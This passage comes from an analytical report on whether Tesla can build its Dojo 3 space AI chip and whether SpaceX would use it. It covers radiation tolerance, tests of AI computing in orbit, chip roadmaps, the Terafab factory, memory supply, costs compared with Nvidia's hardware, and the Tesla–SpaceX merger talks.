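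These codes protect stored data but can't detect mistakes in arithmetic. To catch those, an operator could run every calculation on three chips and take the majority result, but The Next Web pointed out that this triples the hardware. It would add more than $10 million to the cost of each satellite. Checksums are much cheaper. When the chip multiplies two large tables of numbers, it also multiplies their totals and checks that the results agree. This adds little work, although ordinary rounding can hide small errors.

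Tesla could also harden the circuits, for example by making memory cells larger or storing each bit in several places. Hardening uses more silicon and slows the chip, which is partly why van Berkel ruled out fully hardened processors. Tesla might do better to harden only the circuits that control the chip, where one flipped bit can crash the program, and leave the arithmetic units unhardened. That would fit Musk's argument that neural networks tolerate errors better than ordinary programs do.

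Software can also reduce the damage. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that the programs managing the computers should account for the satellite's orbit and physical condition. Such a program could save a copy of the model just before the satellite enters the radiation over the South Atlantic, then check the parameters more often until the satellite leaves it.

### AI computers tested in orbit

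Starcloud has come closest to testing training in orbit. In December 2025, the company announced that its 60-kilogram satellite had used an H100 chip to train NanoGPT, a small teaching model, on the works of Shakespeare. On the ground, the standard version of this exercise takes a few minutes on one data center chip. The run in orbit showed that an H100 can complete the steps of training there, but it required no links to other satellites and was too short to reveal much about the effects of radiation.

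In 2024, Starcloud argued for training in space, but its chief executive, Philip Johnston, now expects inference to dominate at first because of bandwidth and latency limits, according to Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with him.

The other tests have mainly involved inference. Forethought reported that China's Three-Body constellation has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 on its satellites. Google's first Suncatcher satellite used one chip to generate its haiku, and Google needs a second satellite to test the laser links its plan depends on.

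No company appears to have trained a model across two or more satellites. SpaceX could be the first to try, using the two AI1 prototypes it plans to launch in 2027, if both carry working computers and a laser links them. Even a small training run would show how long the chips wait for each exchange of data and how often radiation ruins a training step.

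## Whether Tesla can make Dojo 3 and whether SpaceX would fly it

Tesla has not given a date for Dojo 3 or announced who will manufacture it, and SpaceX has chosen Nvidia's hardware for its first AI satellites. Tesla therefore has to finish the design, get it made in large numbers and then give SpaceX a reason to switch.

### Chips ahead of Dojo 3

The AI5 chip comes before Dojo 3. Tesla taped it out for TSMC in April 2026, and Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, reported a second tape-out for Samsung in July. Each manufacturer has its own rules for the size and spacing of wires and transistors, so Tesla's engineers had to lay out the chip twice to get a second supplier.

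TSMC will make the AI5 in Arizona and Samsung in Texas, with volume production planned for April 2027, according to EconoTimes. Musk gave the date as the second quarter of 2027 at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, 凤凰网 reported. In June 2024 he had expected the chip around the end of 2025.

Samsung will also make the AI6, under a contract from July 2025 worth about $16.5 billion. The contract should run until 2033, according to *马斯克的芯片梦，要靠这个清华人来落地* (袁, 2026).

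| Chip | Manufacturer | Status in early December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | TSMC and Samsung | taped out for both | second quarter of 2027 |
| AI6 | Samsung | in development | after the AI5 |
| D3 | none announced | on the roadmap | no date |

Tesla can develop D3 and the AI6 at the same time if it has enough engineers. Musk's targets imply that SpaceX would need D3 in large numbers by the end of 2028. The AI5 takes about a year to go from tape-out to volume production. At that pace, Tesla would have to tape out D3 by late 2027.

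D3 will probably take longer because its chiplets and stacked memory make it harder to assemble and test. The first Dojo took 23 months to go from a working tile to production. If D3 took as long, Tesla would need working hardware by January 2027, and nobody has yet reported a tape-out.

### The cancelled AI4.5

The AI4.5 was going to be the next chip for Tesla's cars. In early December 2026, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned it. Tesla has not confirmed the report, but it fits Musk's earlier public statements.

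Musk announced the chip on 22 April as a modest upgrade. It would have 32 gigabytes of memory instead of the AI4's 16 and about 10% more computing power and memory bandwidth, and it would go into production in mid-2027. On 22 November he said that Tesla had cut the memory to 24 gigabytes because of high prices, according to *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* (刘, 2026). The report of the cancellation came about ten days later.

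*Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that Tesla had switched the AI4.5 to LPDDR5X, a low-power memory used in phones, and that the chip then could not move data fast enough. D3 is unlikely to fail for the same reason, since HBM is much faster. But it is more exposed to memory prices because it will need far more memory than a car chip, and of a more expensive kind. Musk says memory and storage prices have already doubled the cost of the AI4.

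The cancellation also gives the chip team more work. Tesla is considering the AI5 and AI6 for its cars, but both draw enough power to reduce a car's range, so engineers are looking at simpler versions. They may also have to add safeguards to make the chips reliable enough for driving, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). Some of these engineers could otherwise have worked on D3.

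Cancelling a chip that doesn't work well is sensible, and Tesla does finish some of its designs, such as the AI5. Still, the AI4.5 was a small change to a chip Tesla already uses, and Musk was adjusting its specifications days before the report. He had dropped Dojo 2 in much the same way, weeks after promising it. D3, by contrast with the AI4.5, is a completely new design, and it has no production date. Its place on the roadmap is good evidence that in November 2026 Tesla wanted to build it, but makes it only slightly more likely that Tesla will.

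### Terafab

Terafab is Musk's long-term answer to the chip shortage. He proposed it on an earnings call in January 2026 and presented it on 21 March. According to S&P Global's *Tesla and SpaceX to build advanced chip facility Terafab in Austin* (2026), the plan was for two facilities in Austin, Texas, each making a single chip design. One would make chips for cars and Optimus robots, and the other for SpaceX's orbital data centers.

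S&P Global described the space chip as SpaceX's and did not mention Dojo. Terafab links itself to D3 through the slogan on its website, "D3 Powering Space."

Intel joined the project in April to help with manufacturing, and Musk has said that Terafab will use 14A, Intel's next process. In August, Tesla and SpaceX announced a site in Grimes County, Texas, and a first investment of $16.8 billion. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) reports that the site will cover more than 100 million square feet and create at least 3,000 jobs. Tesla is also building a smaller research factory in Austin, where it expects to start installing equipment in the first half of 2027.

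The first investment can't pay for all of Terafab. It comes to $168 per square foot, which might cover an ordinary industrial building, but machines make up most of a chip factory's cost. The earlier plans were to spend about $55 billion on one phase and up to $119 billion on several, according to 袁.

The first phase might be enough for Dojo 3, though. Suppose each D3 package has two 800-square-millimeter processor dies, close to the largest size chipmakers can print, and 72 packages fill a 250-kilowatt satellite, as with Nvidia's Rubin. Ten gigawatts a year would then require 40,000 satellites and 2.9 million packages. With one fatal defect per ten square centimeters, a standard wafer would yield about 29 good dies, so Tesla would need 200,000 wafers a year, or about 17,000 a month.

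Musk's Dojo 3 target would take about 17,000 wafers a month. A single factory of ordinary size could make the processors if it made nothing else. TSMC planned to process 20,000 wafers a month at its first factory in Arizona, which it originally expected to cost $12 billion. Musk's eventual goal for Terafab is a terawatt of computing a year, which is 100 times the Dojo 3 target and would take 1.7 million wafers a month.

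The schedule is harder to believe than the size of the first phase. In October, Musk hoped for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, a target he called "very aggressive" and gave "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). By the shareholder meeting six weeks later, the target was the end of 2028, with the first test chips in June 2027 if all goes well. More experienced companies have missed much easier targets, as figures from 袁 show.

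| Factory | Announced or begun | First target for production | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Intel, Ohio | 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Terafab, Texas | 2026 | third quarter of 2028 | end of 2028 |

The two fastest of these projects needed about five years. If Terafab took as long, it would reach volume production in 2031.

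Terafab will be late for Dojo 3 even if it keeps to its schedule. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory. Tesla would then have to package and test the chips, and SpaceX would have to build them into satellites. Satellites with D3 chips from Terafab could hardly launch in large numbers before the middle of 2029.

Tesla is talking to Intel about making its AI chips on 14A as a backup, according to Faisal. The backup would help if Terafab's construction fell behind, but not if 14A were late, because Terafab is also meant to use 14A. Tesla could avoid both risks by having Samsung or TSMC make D3 on the processes they already use for the AI5.

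### Memory and packaging

Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has named a supplier for D3's HBM. Outside China, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. If each D3 had eight stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin, ten gigawatts a year would take 23 million stacks. Tesla would have to compete for them with Nvidia and other large buyers, who reserve supplies well in advance.

Tesla hopes to make its own memory eventually. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said that the Austin factory would secure Tesla's supply of "essential logic and memory chips," but that the project was still in its early stages. At the shareholder meeting, Musk presented Terafab as a way around bottlenecks in memory, packaging and processors.

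Processors and memory need quite different manufacturing processes, and stacking the memory into HBM is a further step. Tesla has not mass-produced either kind of chip, so it will almost certainly have to buy the HBM for any D3 that flies before 2030.

Packaging should be easier to buy. Intel and TSMC both offer the 2.5D and 3D methods in the roadmap, although Nvidia uses much of TSMC's capacity. Before Intel joined Terafab, Korean media reported that it would package D3. Intel's role in Terafab makes those reports more plausible, but Tesla has not confirmed them.

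### Departures and hires

Shishuang Sun, Tesla's senior director of AI hardware design, left for DensityAI in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026). Dojo's former leader founded the startup with other Tesla engineers, and Sun took charge of its packaging and system hardware. D3 would be far more demanding than a car chip in both areas. Tesla had largely finished designing the AI5 by then, so his departure probably matters more for D3 than for the AI5.

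Tesla's best-known hire of the year is Gary Jiang, who joined in June after almost 18 years at Intel. He managed factories there and helped prepare Intel's 18A process for mass production. Shilov (2026) thought Tesla had probably hired him to oversee Terafab's use of 14A, the successor to 18A (*Tesla hires 17-year Intel veteran responsible for billion-dollar fab startups*).

Jiang has experience running factories, which Tesla most lacked for Terafab, but he does not design chips, so he does not replace Sun. Tesla does not appear to have said who leads Dojo 3 or how many chip designers it has hired since Musk's public appeal in January.

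### Why SpaceX might switch from Nvidia

On 5 August, SpaceX announced that it would design the computers for its AI1 satellites with Nvidia. They will use Nvidia's Rubin processors for AI and its Vera processors for general computing, 袁 reported. SpaceX therefore gets a complete computer, with software that AI developers already use and fast links between chips. Tesla would have to match all of this, not just the processor. The first Dojo needed its own network protocol and interface cards as well as its own chip.

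Price is the best reason for SpaceX to switch from Nvidia to D3. Nvidia spends about a quarter of a product's price on making it. The Nvidia hardware for a 150-kilowatt satellite sells for about $5.3 million. If Tesla could make D3 as cheaply as Nvidia makes the Rubin, and sold it at cost, SpaceX would pay about $1.3 million.

With the same Nvidia hardware, computing in orbit becomes more expensive than on the ground once the satellite and its launch cost more than about $1.1 million. Adding that $1.1 million to the cost of the hardware gives a total of $6.4 million with Nvidia's and $2.4 million with D3. D3 would then be the better buy even if it did only 40% as much work per watt as Nvidia's.

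That threshold is low, but the example favors Tesla. Nvidia buys far more memory and packaging, so it probably pays less for them. Tesla would also have to recover the cost of designing the chip and writing its software. At $26 billion saved per gigawatt, that cost would hardly matter if SpaceX launched ten gigawatts a year, but it would matter a lot if SpaceX launched only a few hundred satellites.

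Nvidia could also respond by cutting its prices. Dojo 3 might then save SpaceX money even if it never flies, because a credible alternative would help SpaceX negotiate.

### What Tesla would gain

SpaceX would presumably own and pay for the satellites, since it holds the license, plans to build them in its own factory and already sells computing to other companies. Tesla has not announced that it will pay for any, so its obvious way to make money from D3 is to sell the chips to SpaceX.

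No published contract or filing appears to commit SpaceX to buying Dojo 3 chips. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists the existing ties between the companies as a stake, a supply contract, a shared chief executive and the chip plant, but it does not connect the supply contract with Dojo. The clearest public statements are still Musk's posts and the slogan on Terafab's website, and neither obliges SpaceX to buy anything.

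If SpaceX bought D3, the price would determine which company benefits. At $1.3 million per satellite, SpaceX would get the entire saving and Tesla would not recover its design costs. At $5.3 million, Tesla would earn the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia, but SpaceX would have no financial reason to switch. Musk runs both companies, so shareholders of either one would have reason to question the price.

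Tesla's shareholders would gain very little from SpaceX's side of the deal. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX took it over, which is about 0.1% of investors' $1.8 trillion valuation of SpaceX in June. Even if the stake has since tripled in value, Tesla would receive less than half a cent of each dollar SpaceX earned in orbit.

Tesla doesn't need a space chip for its own work, either. It discusses the Austin factory under the heading "AI Inference Compute" and says its chips are "for our products." For training, it describes two Texas clusters, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2, which together had more than 205 megawatts by mid-2026. These parts of the document don't mention Dojo or space.

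Tesla expects to have 400 megawatts of training computers by the end of the year, according to 凤凰网. That is 4% of the ten gigawatts a year that Musk wants to launch with Dojo 3. Tesla would therefore design the chip almost entirely for SpaceX, using engineers it also needs for its cars and robots.

It is also unclear how Tesla and SpaceX will share Terafab. The $16.8 billion is a joint figure, and The Information's *Elon Musk’s Terafab Blurs the Line Between SpaceX and Tesla* treats the two companies as already hard to separate at the factory. If Tesla pays for the production line that makes SpaceX's chips, its shareholders will take on much of the risk of the orbital business without owning the satellites.

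### The merger talks

A merger would largely remove the price problem, because the same shareholders would own both the chip and the satellite. Tesla's investors would receive SpaceX shares instead of cash, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). They would then own part of the orbital data centers, whether or not those centers used Dojo 3.

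Tesla and SpaceX had not agreed on a merger by the meeting of 3 December. Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board and leads its special committee on the merger, said the talks were progressing but "we cannot guarantee" an agreement. She also said Tesla and Musk would not answer questions about the merger, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

Others expect the merger talks to move quickly. The Information wrote that Tesla and SpaceX could put a proposal to shareholders by the end of the year. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reported that CNBC's sources expected a deal by Christmas. *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (Sriram and Roy, 2026) reported that the merged company would be worth about $3.5 trillion.

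The main hurdles to the deal are the exchange ratio, which sets how many SpaceX shares Tesla's investors would receive for each Tesla share, and the shareholder vote. Holders of more than half of all Tesla shares, at least 1.98 billion, must approve the deal, and unvoted shares count against it. Musk owns nearly a fifth of Tesla. If he can vote his shares and supports the deal, it would still need about three eighths of the remaining shares. He is staying out of the talks, but SpaceX has said that any deal would need his approval.

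On 29 September, Tesla signed $30 billion of credit agreements that allow it to merge with a company Musk controls, Cape Fear Advisors found, if two of the three main rating agencies rate Tesla as investment grade from the announcement until at least 90 days later. All three did so in October, although Moody's gave Tesla its lowest investment-grade rating. Tesla had not borrowed any of the money, so if it lost the required ratings, it could still merge but would lose this reserve of credit.

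A merged company would still have to choose between D3 and Nvidia's chips. It would have more reason to choose D3, because it would keep the whole saving. But it could decide that its chip designers would be more useful working on the AI6, and continue buying Nvidia's chips for its satellites.

Accounts of the shareholder meeting from 凤凰网 and Modern Robotics & A.I. do not mention Dojo or computing in orbit. Musk presented Terafab mainly as a source of chips for Optimus, and argued that existing suppliers could not make enough chips for large numbers of robots. If Terafab starts late or on a small scale, SpaceX's satellites will have to compete with those robots for the chips it makes.
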